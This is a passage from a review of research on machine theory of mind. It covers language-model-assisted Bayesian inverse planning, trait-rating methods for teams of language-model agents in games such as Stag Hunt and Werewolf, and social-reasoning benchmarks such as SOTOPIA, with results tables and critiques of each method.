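The third column is the most useful for judging what grounding adds. Gemini was given the correct structure and still could not reason from it reliably, so writing down goals and beliefs was not enough here without a reliable way to calculate with them. LIRAS had a less consistent advantage over o3, which scored higher in three of the nine rows but did poorly with reusable keys. In one puzzle, the same path suggests a single gem if each key works once, but suggests two gems equally if keys can be reused. People and LIRAS changed their ratings to match the rule. o3 did roughly the reverse, rating the two gems about equally likely when each key worked once and favouring a single gem when keys could be reused.

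### Systems in which the language model supplies the probabilities

A planner can search only a world that a person or program has described in formal rules. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) replaced the planner with a language model in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*. In their system, LAIP, the model lists hypotheses about what a person prefers. Then, in a separate call for each hypothesis, it estimates how likely each available action would be if that hypothesis were true. Ordinary code applies Bayes' rule to the estimates.

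The main test of LAIP has three restaurants, and a person can see only some of them from each room. The person walks towards the Japanese restaurant, reaches a room from which they can see whether it is open, then turns round and eats at the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the best explanation is that the person likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. LAIP with GPT-4o gave this hypothesis, one of 20, a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o gave it 11.9% when it followed LAIP's steps in a single chain of thought, and 1.2% when it answered directly, which is less than the 5% it would get if all 20 were equally likely. In another version, the person took the same route but the Japanese restaurant was open, and LAIP gave the hypothesis only 0.3%.

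Gelpí and colleagues also tested whether the language model could apply Bayes' rule itself. GPT-4o did about as well as ordinary code, but the smaller models Mixtral and Gemma 2 did clearly worse. With GPT-4o, LAIP's probabilities correlated at 0.94 with those of an ideal Bayesian calculation. The researchers had no human answers for this task, but they argue that people would probably agree because similar calculations matched people's judgments in earlier studies. This argument is plausible but indirect.

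LAIP was also tested on a harder task, the questions about goals in MMToM-QA. With GPT-4, it scored 67.5%, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. Most of the gain came from questions in which the person's beliefs change during the search, where LAIP raised GPT-4's score from 2.7% to 80.4%. It helped very little when the person held a false belief, raising the score from 42.7% to 46.6%, compared with 76.7% for people.

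### Choosing which mental states to include

The system in *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) selects which mental states to model for each question, because including every possible one takes time and can add noise. A question about where Sally will look requires modeling her beliefs, while a question about a surprise present may also require modeling what one person thinks another wants.

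A language model first extracts the actions, utterances and physical facts, and proposes the smallest set of mental states that might answer the question. For each of these, it suggests a few possible values, discards the implausible ones and estimates the likelihoods. AutoToM computes the posterior and scores the result:

utility = −(entropy of the answer) − 0.02 × (number of mental variables)

Entropy measures uncertainty, and is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 0.693 when two answers have 0.5 each. If the utility is below −0.693, AutoToM tries adding a goal, a belief, an observation or a belief about somebody else's mind, and keeps whichever addition raises the utility most. If no addition helps enough, it goes back one step in the story and repeats the process.

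In one test story, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them, and she then starts to arrange a bouquet with them. AutoToM has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. It begins with two mental variables, what she observed and what she believes. Whether she noticed the damage is unclear from the story, so each answer gets a probability of 0.5 and the utility is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, just below the cut-off. AutoToM then adds her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and uses her action as evidence. Someone with that goal would not choose roses she knew to be damaged, so the probability that she believes they are fresh rises to 0.97. The utility rises to −0.135 − 0.06 = −0.195, which is above the cut-off, so AutoToM answers.

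The cut-off is quite lenient. With three mental variables and two possible answers, AutoToM can stop once one answer reaches a probability of about 0.67. The formula also measures confidence rather than accuracy, since the system has no correct answer to check against. A small model that is confident but wrong will pass, and AutoToM will never look for the variable that would have corrected it.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o throughout and tested AutoToM on five benchmarks. All scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

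| | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | HiToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 77.0 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| AutoToM | 88.3 | 86.9 | 75.5 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 80.9 |
| AutoToM, last step of the story only | 68.4 | 77.8 | 74.3 | 78.3 | 44.5 | 68.7 |
| AutoToM, no added variables | 85.8 | 78.3 | 76.2 | 77.9 | 66.5 | 76.9 |
| AutoToM, same variables every time | 76.0 | 86.5 | 79.8 | 50.8 | 67.0 | 72.0 |
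| AutoToM, variables chosen by researchers | 88.8 | 86.8 | 79.8 | 84.0 | 74.0 | 82.7 |

Choosing the variables automatically lowers the average score by less than two points compared with having researchers choose them. Using the same variables every time works well for a lone person searching a flat, as in MMToM-QA, but fails badly in MuMa-ToM, where people reason about one another. A version that always used the whole story scored 78.0% on average, slightly below the full system, and needed almost twice as much text.

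The Bayesian step may not be what raises scores on multiple-choice questions. PDDL-MIND computes no probabilities, yet with GPT-4o it scored higher than AutoToM on both MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM. The methods used different inputs and prompts, so we can't rank them by these scores, but an accurate record of events seems to be enough to get much of AutoToM's performance.

### Following one person through a story

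Kim and colleagues describe people's thoughts in ordinary sentences instead of named variables. Their method, thought-tracing, borrows from sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical technique that keeps a small set of guesses and updates it as evidence arrives.

The language model splits the story into steps and notes what the person did and perceived at each one. It then writes four hypotheses about what the person is thinking. At every later step, it rewrites each hypothesis to reflect new events and rates how likely the person's latest action would be if that hypothesis were true. It chooses each rating from six options, ranging from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)", and the program converts these ratings into weights. Kim and colleagues found that this method worked better than reading probabilities directly from the model's output.

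Suppose one hypothesis gets 0.9 and the other three get 0.1 each. The weights become 0.75 for the first and 0.083 for each of the others. The effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, measures how many useful hypotheses remain. Here it is 1.7 out of 4. When this number drops too low, the program draws a new set of four from the existing hypotheses in proportion to their weights, so on average the strong hypothesis gets three of the four places. If the hypotheses become too similar, the model paraphrases them. At the end, the model writes a weighted summary for each step.

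This method simplifies the real statistical method in two ways. First, the published formula sets each new weight from the latest action alone, without multiplying by the previous weight, so earlier evidence affects the result only through the wording of the hypotheses and through resampling. Second, paraphrasing a hypothesis doesn't change its meaning, so it does little to help when all the hypotheses are wrong.

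Thought-tracing still helped on most tests. On ParaToMi, the reworded Sally-Anne stories, GPT-4o scored 59.5% alone, 67.0% with chain of thought and 76.0% with thought-tracing. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 73.0% at its highest effort setting. It answered 97.0% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 49.0% of the true-belief ones, so it too often treated people as mistaken. GPT-4o alone had the opposite problem, scoring 38.5% on false-belief questions and 80.5% on true-belief ones. With thought-tracing, its false-belief score rose to 84.5% and its true-belief score fell to 67.5%.

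The results on MMToM-QA were weaker. GPT-4o scored 69.0% with thought-tracing and chain of thought together, while o1 scored 76.5% without either. On questions about goals, GPT-4o with both methods scored only 42.9%. The paper lists plain chain of thought at 56.1% on the same questions, but that row contains a mistake, because its overall average of 56.0% is inconsistent with its scores of 82.3% and 56.1% on the two halves.

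### Beliefs that influence one another

Thought-tracing and AutoToM both weigh a handful of competing hypotheses. A resident deciding whether to flee a wildfire has several beliefs at once, such as that her home is in danger and that she might be injured, and holding one makes her more likely to hold the other. Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, argue that earlier systems miss these connections because they treat beliefs as static and independent.

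Their system represents a person's mind as a graph in which each point is a belief the person either holds or doesn't. Links record how strongly two beliefs support or suppress each other. For example, suppose the system gives the resident believing both that her home is in danger and that she will be injured three times the weight of any other combination of the two beliefs. If she doesn't think her home is in danger, the probability that she expects to be injured is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If she does, it is 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75. Her earlier beliefs also affect her current ones, so worry can build up over several warnings before she acts.

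The language model turns each observation into a list of numbers that represent its meaning, but it doesn't supply the probabilities. The system learns from records of real evacuations how those numbers should affect beliefs and how combinations of beliefs lead people to wait, look for information, prepare or leave. It does this without labels for what the residents believed. As with any attempt to infer beliefs from behaviour alone, the system could therefore swap the meanings of "in danger" and "not in danger" everywhere and predict the same actions equally well. Chen and colleagues prevent the swap by tying each belief to the language model's representation of the words.

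They report better predictions of people's actions on several evacuation datasets, and they also compared the inferred beliefs with what residents said about their own thinking. The second comparison matters more for grounding, because a system can predict an evacuation without getting the reasons right. The approach needs a fixed list of beliefs, and each added belief doubles the number of combinations, from 1,024 with ten beliefs to more than a million with 20.

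### Where inverse planning goes wrong

The planner-based systems depend on their description of the world. LIRAS writes its own rules, but its instructions list the size of the grid and every action the person can take. The researchers also had to discard and regenerate rules that would not run. LIRAS cannot yet handle continuous movement or competition between people. If a rule runs but is wrong, the system will calculate a precise posterior from an incorrect description of the world.

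Precise inference also takes more computation as worlds get larger. LaBToM considers every way of dividing a player's belief, in thirds, among the possible arrangements of the keys. Ten arrangements give 220 possible beliefs and 100 give 171,700, before combining them with goals. AutoToM avoids such lists but calls the language model about 30 times per question on average.

Another weakness is that language models can supply inaccurate likelihoods. Zhang and colleagues report that this can happen when several hypotheses are similar, in which case a small error may decide which one ranks highest. If GPT-4o put Mary's two likelihoods at 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the probability of the leading explanation would drop from 0.75 to 0.44. Errors multiply over several actions. Five actions that each favour one hypothesis by 9 to 1 together favour it by about 59,000 to 1, but if each favours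 it by 7 to 3, the total is only about 69 to 1.

A calculation cannot choose an explanation that is missing from its list. If the list contains only biscuits and milk, their posterior probabilities will add up to 1 even if Mary is looking for a mug. Language models help because they can suggest explanations a researcher would not have thought of, although Zhang and colleagues found that some of AutoToM's suggestions were irrelevant to the question. Gelpí and colleagues add that a model may suggest stereotypes, which the calculation would then make look objective.

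Finally, people are not always rational. The softmax rule accounts for random mistakes but not for habits and biases, which are systematic. If Mary opens the cupboard whenever she enters the kitchen, the likelihood of that action is 1 under every hypothesis, so we should infer nothing about her goals or beliefs from it. A system that assumes her action is purposeful will still infer that she wants biscuits. It can also mistake a bad plan for a false belief, since either can lead someone to the wrong door.

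### What the probabilities tell us

In both versions of the example, a verbal answer to what Mary wants would be "biscuits", but the posterior probability of that answer is 0.83 in one and 0.64 in the other. Readers can trace the difference to a single number, the probability that she believes the biscuits are in the cupboard. Researchers can therefore test a counterfactual edit exactly, because Bayes' rule determines how much the posterior should change.

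Systems differ in how far the posterior explains their answers. In NIPE, LaBToM and LIRAS, the answer is calculated from the stated goals, beliefs and costs, so these explain it even when they are wrong about the person. AutoToM's final calculation is equally open to inspection, but each likelihood comes from a language model, and nobody can see why it gave 0.9 rather than 0.7. In thought-tracing, the answering model receives the hypotheses along with the original story, so it could answer from the story alone.

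Only the planner-based systems have direct evidence that their probabilities match human judgement in degree, and it comes from puzzles on small grids. That evidence is also limited because it relies on correlation with people's judgements, which would not change if a system halved all its probabilities. Ying and colleagues chose LaBToM's word thresholds to fit the same kind of ratings they then used to evaluate it. Because LaBToM divides beliefs into thirds, its thresholds of 0.75 for "believes" and 0.95 for "must" pick out the same beliefs.

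There is also some doubt about what people's ratings measure. In the study where players knew what was in the boxes, Ying and colleagues got a better match with people, 0.92 instead of 0.86, when they gave every statement the same starting probability of 0.5. "A red key is in box 1 or box 2" is true in more situations than "a red key is in box 1", and a true posterior would take that into account. People's ratings looked more like a measure of how strongly the actions supported a statement:

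support = P(actions | statement true) / [P(actions | statement true) + P(actions | statement false)]

For the statement that Mary believes the biscuits are in the cupboard, this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83, whatever her brother told her. That matches the posterior in the original example, but the posterior is only 0.36 once we account for what her brother said. The viewers in the experiment had no such information about the boxes, so the result doesn't show that people would ignore it. The result does mean that a system could match people's ratings closely and still overestimate how likely Mary is to believe the biscuits are in the cupboard.

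## Rating partners' traits from their past behaviour

Mary's brother told her that he had moved the biscuits, and we put the chance that she had forgotten at 0.1. A housemate who knows that Mary forgets most of what her brother tells her might put it at 0.5, which brings the probability that she wants biscuits back up to 0.83. The housemate's estimate rests on a trait learned on other days, not on anything Mary did that morning. The systems that infer goals and beliefs mostly start afresh with each story.

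Traits matter more when the same partners interact repeatedly, as language-model agents do when they share a programming job. Agents that track only a teammate's current intentions still don't know whether to trust that teammate with the next task.

A record of a partner's past results only partly substitutes for a rating of their traits. *Model-Based and Model-Free Social Cognition* (Hackel, Berg and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which people chose partners who shared money with them. Some partners gave large sums, and others gave a large proportion of what they had. A partner who gives 20 out of 100 pays better than one who gives 5 out of 10, but the second is more generous. When participants later chose someone to work with on a puzzle, past payouts still influenced their choice, even though only generosity was useful for that task. People evidently track both payouts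 and generosity, but only the trait remains useful when the task changes.

### Warmth and competence

Fiske, Cuddy and Glick argue in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* that people judge one another mainly on warmth and competence. They trace these dimensions to a social animal's need to know whether a stranger means well or ill (warmth) and whether the stranger can act on that intention (competence).

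The idea is older than these names. According to *Managing an Agent's Self-Presentational Strategies During an Interaction*, Asch first recognised how central the two dimensions are to impressions. Rosenberg and colleagues later separated intellectual traits, such as "skillful" and "foolish", from social ones, such as "honest" and "cold". Wojciszke and colleagues found that the two dimensions accounted for almost 82% of the variance in people's overall impressions of others they knew well. That figure concerns how favourable the impressions were, so it doesn't show how well the two dimensions predict behaviour.

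Two dimensions can also be too coarse. *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions* splits the first into warmth and morality, and the second into competence and assertiveness. A warm colleague may still lie, so a partner who has to rely on him needs separate ratings of his warmth and morality.

In terms of inverse planning, a partner's warmth mostly helps predict their likely goals, and their competence helps predict whether their actions will achieve those goals. Neither trait covers what the partner currently believes, so trait ratings can supplement a belief tracker but not replace it.

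### Eight ratings, with evidence

In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) based a method for teams of language models on these dimensions. In this method, Explicit Trait Inference (ETI), an agent rates each partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits.

| Dimension | Trait | What the agent rates |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Goal alignment | Whether the partner attempts things that serve the shared goal, successfully or not |
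| | Collaboration | Its efforts to coordinate or support mutual benefit |
| | Trustworthiness | Whether it keeps commitments and avoids deception |
| | Maliciousness | Deliberate sabotage that goes beyond self-interest |
| Competence | Execution ability | Whether it carries out its chosen actions, wise or not |
| | Reliability | How consistent its quality and strategy are |
| | Adaptability | Whether it adjusts after failures or changes |
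| | Efficiency | Whether it gets good results without wasted effort |

The definitions separate intention from ability, so a partner that tries to help but fails should score high on goal alignment and low on execution ability.

After each interaction, the model reviews the task's goal and what everyone did, said and achieved. It then rates each trait and gives two or three sentences of evidence. Its instructions are to look for dominant patterns and not to react to single events. The latest profiles go into the agent's context whenever it plans, acts or sends a message, along with an instruction to use them to coordinate better. The method needs no training.

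One published profile describes a capable but selfish partner in a game. The model gave the partner 1 for collaboration and 2 for goal alignment, but 5 for trustworthiness and 1 for maliciousness, because it had pursued its own interest without deceiving or sabotaging anybody. A single warmth score would have hidden the difference between selfishness and malice. The profile also reflects noise, as the partner scored only 3 for reliability partly because of occasional failures that the experimenters had added at random.

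### The best reply in a Stag Hunt

Abdurahman and colleagues first tested ETI in two games, where they could calculate the best move. In the Stag Hunt, two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. Hare always earns the agent 2. Stag earns it 5, but only if the partner also hunts stag and succeeds, and otherwise it earns nothing. If the partner chooses stag with probability w (its warmth) and succeeds with probability c (its competence), then

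expected payoff of stag = 5 × w × c
expected payoff of hare = 2

Stag is therefore the better choice only when w × c is above 0.4. If the partner's hunts always succeed, stag is worth 0.75 with a partner who cooperates with probability 0.15, and 4.25 with one who cooperates with probability 0.85. In the noisy version of the game, the partner's competence is also either 0.15 or 0.85.

| Partner chooses stag | Partner succeeds | Stag is worth | Best reply |
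|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 3.61 | stag |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.64 | hare |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.64 | hare |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.11 | hare |

The partners were scripts that drew their moves from fixed probabilities, either 0 and 1 or 0.15 and 0.85. They never reacted to the agent, so the same reply was best in every round. The agent was Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, which played 25 runs of 50 rounds against each kind of partner. Baseline agents saw the same history and reasoned about it before choosing, but wrote no profile. The first three rows below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed cases and false alarms.

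| | Stag Hunt, baseline | Stag Hunt, ETI | Prisoner's Dilemma, baseline | Prisoner's Dilemma, ETI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging competence | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Judging cooperation | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Choosing the best move | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Deviation from the best payoff | 65% | 15% | 135% | 78% |

Deviations can exceed 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma because its payoffs are losses, and a player can lose more than twice as much as necessary. ETI helped most with judging noisy partners, where it raised F1 for cooperation from the baseline's 0.34 to 0.80 in the Stag Hunt and from 0.02 to 0.49 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

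The baseline agents had all the evidence but lacked a reason to summarise it. Children may be similar. In *Children's Trait Inference and Partner Choice in a Cooperative Game*, Schlingloff‐Nemecz, Stavans and colleagues (2025) showed 436 children and 71 adults animated creatures cracking coconuts. The creatures differed in speed and helpfulness, and in most of the experiments participants chose one to play with. The researchers conclude that inferring traits may not follow naturally from understanding actions, and that it depends on learning and on how the experimenter frames the task. Children began to use such inferences to choose partners by about age seven. ETI's prompt provides this kind of framing.

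Much of ETI's gain in the Stag Hunt, however, could come from making Qwen more cautious with everybody. Hare is the best reply to three of the four kinds of partner, so an agent that always hunted hare would choose correctly in 75% of rounds. Against fully consistent partners, it would lose 60% of the possible payoff with the one kind worth joining and nothing with the other three. Its average deviation would therefore be 15%, the same as ETI's. With noisy partners, the hare hunter's deviation would be about 11%. An agent that always hunted stag would deviate by 75% on average, not far from the baseline's 65%. With ETI, Qwen's judgments of who was cooperative improved, and its F1 for choices passed 0.8 as the games went on, which suggests that it also learned to tell partners apart. Separate scores for each kind of partner would settle how much of the gain came from caution.

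The Prisoner's Dilemma tests only the competence half of the profile. In this version, testifying against a competent partner is always better than staying silent, whether the partner testifies (a loss of 2 instead of 10) or stays silent (0 instead of 0.5). Against a partner whose moves fail, the agent loses 5 by testifying and 0.5 by staying silent. The best move therefore depends only on competence, and because the scripted partner never retaliates or returns a favour, knowing its warmth can't improve the agent's choice.

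### Reusing a profile, and getting stuck with it

If traits are stable, an agent shouldn't need to keep rating its partners. Abdurahman and colleagues let agents play 25 rounds and then froze the resulting trait profiles. They gave these profiles to agents starting a new game against the same kind of partner, with no record of the earlier rounds. The frozen profiles worked about as well as continuously updated ones, and better in the early rounds.

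Profiles also carried over between games, though less evenly. Agents that had profiled a partner in the Stag Hunt judged its competence in the Prisoner's Dilemma with an F1 of 0.97. In the other direction, the F1 for competence was 0.79, slightly below the 0.85 that agents achieved without a profile.

Assuming that traits are stable hurts performance when a partner changes. In another experiment, the scripted partner's traits switched at round 25, for example from cooperative to uncooperative. In the Stag Hunt, ETI agents judged the new competence level less accurately than the baseline did (0.59 against 0.71) and made worse choices. Some kept proposing stag for several rounds, citing evidence from before the switch. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ETI agents still judged the new traits better than the baseline did, but they also adapted slowly.

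Suppose an agent estimates w from every round so far and switches to hare when the estimate falls below 0.4. Its partner, whose hunts always succeed, cooperates for 25 rounds and then stops. The estimate would take another 38 rounds to fall below 0.4, but the game has only 25 left. An agent that considered only the last ten rounds would switch after seven. With a window of three rounds, however, the estimate for a partner who hunts stag 85% of the time would fall below 0.4 by chance about 6% of the time. ETI agents don't calculate frequencies, but the instruction to look for dominant patterns pushes them towards relying on a longer history. Abdurahman and colleagues suggest sliding windows or explicit checks for change, but have not tested them.

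*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation between language-model agents, includes games in which players can see a record of a co-player's past behaviour. Here too, shorter records worked better than longer ones, and adding higher-order information about the co-player's past did slightly more harm than good. Records helped less than letting the same agents play each other repeatedly. Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history at all. This supports ETI's premise that agents make poor use of a raw history, but it also suggests that more information about a partner doesn't automatically produce more cooperation.

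### Teams of agents on longer tasks

MultiAgentBench, a 2025 benchmark, has tasks closer to what people want agents to do. Abdurahman and colleagues used four of its scenarios: three agents writing code, either as peers or under a planner; five agents drafting a research proposal; buyers and sellers bargaining; and nine agents playing Werewolf, a party game in which hidden werewolves try to outlast the villagers. They ran each scenario 100 times with Qwen3-8B and with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The baseline already included reasoning steps written for each task.

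They also exchanged profiles, so that one model wrote the ratings and the other acted on them. Each cell below gives the task score, then the coordination score.

| Agents | Profiles written by | Werewolf | Bargaining | Coding, peers | Coding, planner | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | nobody | 25.3 / 54.3 | 57.2 / 77.5 | 51.2 / 57.0 | 45.8 / 52.2 | 69.8 / 56.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 29.5 / 55.6 | 57.0 / 70.1 | 53.3 / 73.5 | 50.7 / 73.0 | 68.3 / 73.2 |
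| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen | 36.5 / 57.6 | 58.8 / 69.7 | 52.8 / 74.4 | 50.2 / 74.4 | 70.3 / 69.8 |
| Qwen | nobody | 43.3 / 60.2 | 59.1 / 75.0 | 57.4 / 74.3 | 45.8 / 60.4 | 62.8 / 70.6 |
| Qwen | GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 / 59.5 | 55.7 / 88.8 | 56.4 / 84.4 | 52.1 / 66.8 | 76.0 / 77.1 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 55.8 / 65.2 | 60.5 / 79.4 | 56.8 / 86.5 | 53.0 / 66.3 | 70.0 / 78.4 |

Coordination usually improved, often by a lot. Task scores improved less consistently, and when Qwen agents wrote code as peers, their task score fell slightly even though their coordination score rose by 12 points. The coordination score calls for some caution because GPT-4o grades communication and planning, and ETI makes agents talk more. Qwen agents working as peers used 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) with their own profiles, compared with 62,000 without. But talking more doesn't guarantee a high score.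 In bargaining, GPT-4o-mini agents communicated more with profiles, and their coordination score fell from 77.5 to about 70.

### Does the content of the profiles matter?

Abdurahman and colleagues argue that the gains come from the information in the profiles, not from the extra text or the reminder to think about others. Qwen's ratings usually spanned the whole scale, while GPT-4o-mini's clustered around mildly positive values everywhere except in coding. For example, Qwen gave a seller that kept repeating its asking price 2 for both adaptability and collaboration, while GPT-4o-mini gave it 4 for both. If the information matters, Qwen's sharper profiles should help more, whichever model uses them. This was the case in Werewolf, where GPT-4o-mini villagers won 26% of games without profiles, 32% with their own and 44% with Qwen's.

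The other scenarios fit this account less well. GPT-4o-mini's profiles significantly raised coordination in seven of the ten pairings of scenario and acting model. Four of the seven are in coding, and these are consistent with the account because both models could draw on error messages and wrote similar profiles. The research results are harder to explain. GPT-4o-mini's ratings there were bland and sometimes suggested malice without reason, but they raised its own coordination score by 16.8 points, compared with 13.4 for Qwen's profiles. GPT-4o-mini's profiles also gave Qwen agents their best task score in research and their best coordination score in bargaining.

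Another weakness of exchanging profiles as a test is that Qwen was already a much better Werewolf player than GPT-4o-mini, winning 54% of games without profiles. The profiles Qwen writes for GPT-4o-mini therefore contain a stronger player's reading of the conversation, with written evidence. GPT-4o-mini might have gained as much from a paragraph of Qwen's analysis with no traits in it.

A cleaner test would keep the format and the instruction but give the agent a profile that does not describe its partner, such as Ethel's profile under Mae's name or one of the same length with 4 for every trait. If coordination stayed high, the benefit would be coming from the reminder. Abdurahman and colleagues ran neither control. The frozen profiles from the two games come closest, because they gave the agent information it could not otherwise have known, and it made better choices from the opening rounds.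 That is reasonable evidence that the profiles' content helps in simple games. Among the longer tasks, the claim is plausible in Werewolf and unproven elsewhere.

### From ratings to votes

In Werewolf, the players' secret roles provide a check on the ratings. Villagers scored 0.75 points higher than werewolves on trustworthiness and 0.73 points lower on maliciousness. These differences are in the right direction but modest on a seven-point scale. The ratings also predicted the votes that followed. Given one player whom the village eliminated and one whom it spared, a statistical model using the ratings would correctly identify the eliminated player about 94% of the time.

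The ratings came before the votes, so the votes can't have caused them, but the same conversation could have led to both. An agent that has just read Ethel's evasive answers may rate her as malicious and vote against her, but it might have voted the same way without rating her. One agent did cite Ethel's "high maliciousness rating" as a reason to suspect her, though the reason an agent states isn't always what produced its answer.

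The Witch's choices are a more direct test, because she decides alone, using her own ratings, whom to poison and whom to protect. The same measure was only 61% for poisoning and 57% for protection, compared with 50% for guessing. She can use each power only once a game, so there are fewer data than for the votes, but the results give little support to the idea that ratings determine an individual agent's choices. The ratings of another special player, the Seer, predicted votes at 93%, but she secretly learns one player's true side each round, so her ratings partly reflect facts she has been told.

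### A stronger model gains less

Abdurahman and colleagues also ran two scenarios with o3, a much larger model from 2025. In Werewolf, villagers played by o3 won 99% of games without profiles and 97% with them. The win rate had almost no room to improve, but the coordination score rose from 82.1 to 84.9 with profiles. In coding, the task score rose from 51.4 to 52.4 and the agents reached more milestones, but their coordination score fell from 85.2 to 81.3. That drop was statistically significant, yet the researchers don't mention it when they discuss these results. On this limited evidence, writing down traits helps small models do something that larger ones already do fairly well without help. The large gains for GPT-4o-mini may not carry over to models released in 2026.

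### Prejudice and pretence

ETI is meant to avoid stereotypes by rating partners' traits from what they do. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* gives an example of how a prediction based on a stereotype can differ from one based on knowledge of the individual. An observer who has seen that girls in mixed maths classes raise their hands less often than boys might predict that Jill won't raise hers. An observer who knows that Jill is good at maths and cares about women's representation in science will predict that she does.

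Ratings based on behaviour can still be prejudiced, because the same behaviour supports different conclusions. A failure may indicate low ability, little effort or bad luck. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) reports that language models choose among such explanations differently depending on a person's gender, race, religion or nationality, with the largest differences between men and women. If a model attributes one programmer's syntax error to low ability and another's to a difficult task, it would give them different competence scores, and the sentence of evidence for each score would look reasonable.

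Bias can also develop without any demographic cue. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (Guo and Xu, 2025) found that agents in simulated workplaces formed stereotypes of one another even when they started from neutral conditions. These stereotypes grew stronger over more rounds and when some agents had power over others. The paper also reports confirmation bias and halo effects, in which one good quality improves the judgment of unrelated ones. ETI is vulnerable to both because the same model rates all eight traits at once and may later act on its own earlier ratings. If an agent gets no further work because its first rating was low, it has no chance to produce better evidence. In one of the published coding examples, an agent whose code kept failing received 1 for every competence trait, and the next plan gave it no work.

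Agents that share profiles of their partners could also spread stereotypes. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) found that stereotypes spread between agents mainly in their first exchange of messages, probably because several agents already held the same stereotype. When agents share a stereotype, their agreement is weak evidence about the partner they are rating.

A partner may also behave well to earn a rating it doesn't deserve. Werewolves do this throughout the game, and ETI's ratings separated the two sides less clearly in the games that villagers lost. Abdurahman and colleagues take the overall gains in Werewolf to suggest that the problem depends on the setting. Their switching experiment, in which a partner cooperates for 25 rounds and then stops, is closer to the dangerous case, but every round had the same stakes. An agent that wanted to exploit a profile would cooperate while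 the stakes were low and defect when the payoff was largest, and a rating averaged over past rounds would be most favourable just before it defected.

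## Using a model of the other person during a conversation

ETI agents rate their partners after each interaction and act on the ratings. In a conversation, an agent has to do something similar before every reply. A buyer who thinks the seller is desperate will offer less than one who thinks the seller has other offers, and anything the seller says may change the buyer's view. The agents in this section write down what their partner might want, think or do, add that text to the prompt, and then choose their next move. They differ mainly in how they decide which description of the partner to keep, and that method determines whether a better score is evidence that the agent understands its partner better.

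### SOTOPIA and its judge

Most of this research uses *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of role-playing exercises. Two characters meet in one of 90 scenarios, and each has a goal the other can't see. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer's goal is to get it for $80, and the seller's is to get $90. The characters have up to 20 turns to speak, gesture or act, and either can leave early.

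A language model then scores each character on seven dimensions. Goal completion, believability and knowledge (how much new and important information the character gained) run from 0 to 10. Relationship and financial benefit run from −5 to 5, while keeping secrets and following social rules run from −10 to 0. Many papers also report an Overall score, the mean of all seven. This mean can only fall between about −4.3 and 5.7, so an Overall score of 3.5 is better than it would be on a scale from 0 to 10.

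When models played the characters, goal completion scores from GPT-4, the original judge, correlated with people's scores at 0.71, compared with only 0.33 for knowledge and 0.22 for secrets. Goal completion is therefore the most trustworthy of the seven scores, but it makes up only a seventh of the Overall score. Later studies changed the judge and the partner, so their scores aren't comparable. For example, Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model from 2024, scored 5.90 for goal completion on the hard scenarios in one of the papers below and 5.26 in another.

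On 20 of the hardest tasks, people talking to each other averaged 6.15 for goal completion, while GPT-4 talking to people averaged 4.85. GPT-4 sometimes bargained as if the seller would not react to its offers. For example, it opened at its target price of $454 and ended up paying more. A person in the same role opened at $400, and people often settled below the target.

### Testing guesses against the partner's next move

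In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested an agent's guesses about its partner by checking whether those guesses predicted what the partner did next. Their agent, built on GPT-4, played games on a map and did not hold conversations. In one game, players collect coloured resources that stand for rock, paper and scissors, then challenge each other.

The agent regularly asks GPT-4 for a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, such as "always plays rock". It also keeps its five best earlier hypotheses and asks what each of them predicts for the next encounter. A correct prediction earns r = 1 and a wrong one r = −1, and the value V of the hypothesis moves part of the way towards that result:

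new V = V + 0.3 × (r − V)

Once a hypothesis's V reaches 0.7, the agent plans around it and stops generating new ones. Starting from 0, this takes four correct predictions in a row (0.30, 0.51, 0.66, 0.76). A single error then lowers V from 0.76 to 0.23, and the agent starts generating hypotheses again. It therefore drops an outdated view much faster than the ETI agents, which kept citing evidence from before their partner changed.

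Against an opponent that always played rock, Hypothetical Minds earned an average reward of 50.5. PlanReAct, a baseline with the same prompts and planning steps but no hypotheses about the opponent, earned 15.6. Against opponents that mostly switched strategy after the first encounter, the scores were 48.5 and 9.0. The advantage almost disappeared against an opponent that always countered the agent's previous move (23.2 and 21.1). In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an older reinforcement learning method did best overall, perhaps because it collected resources more efficiently.

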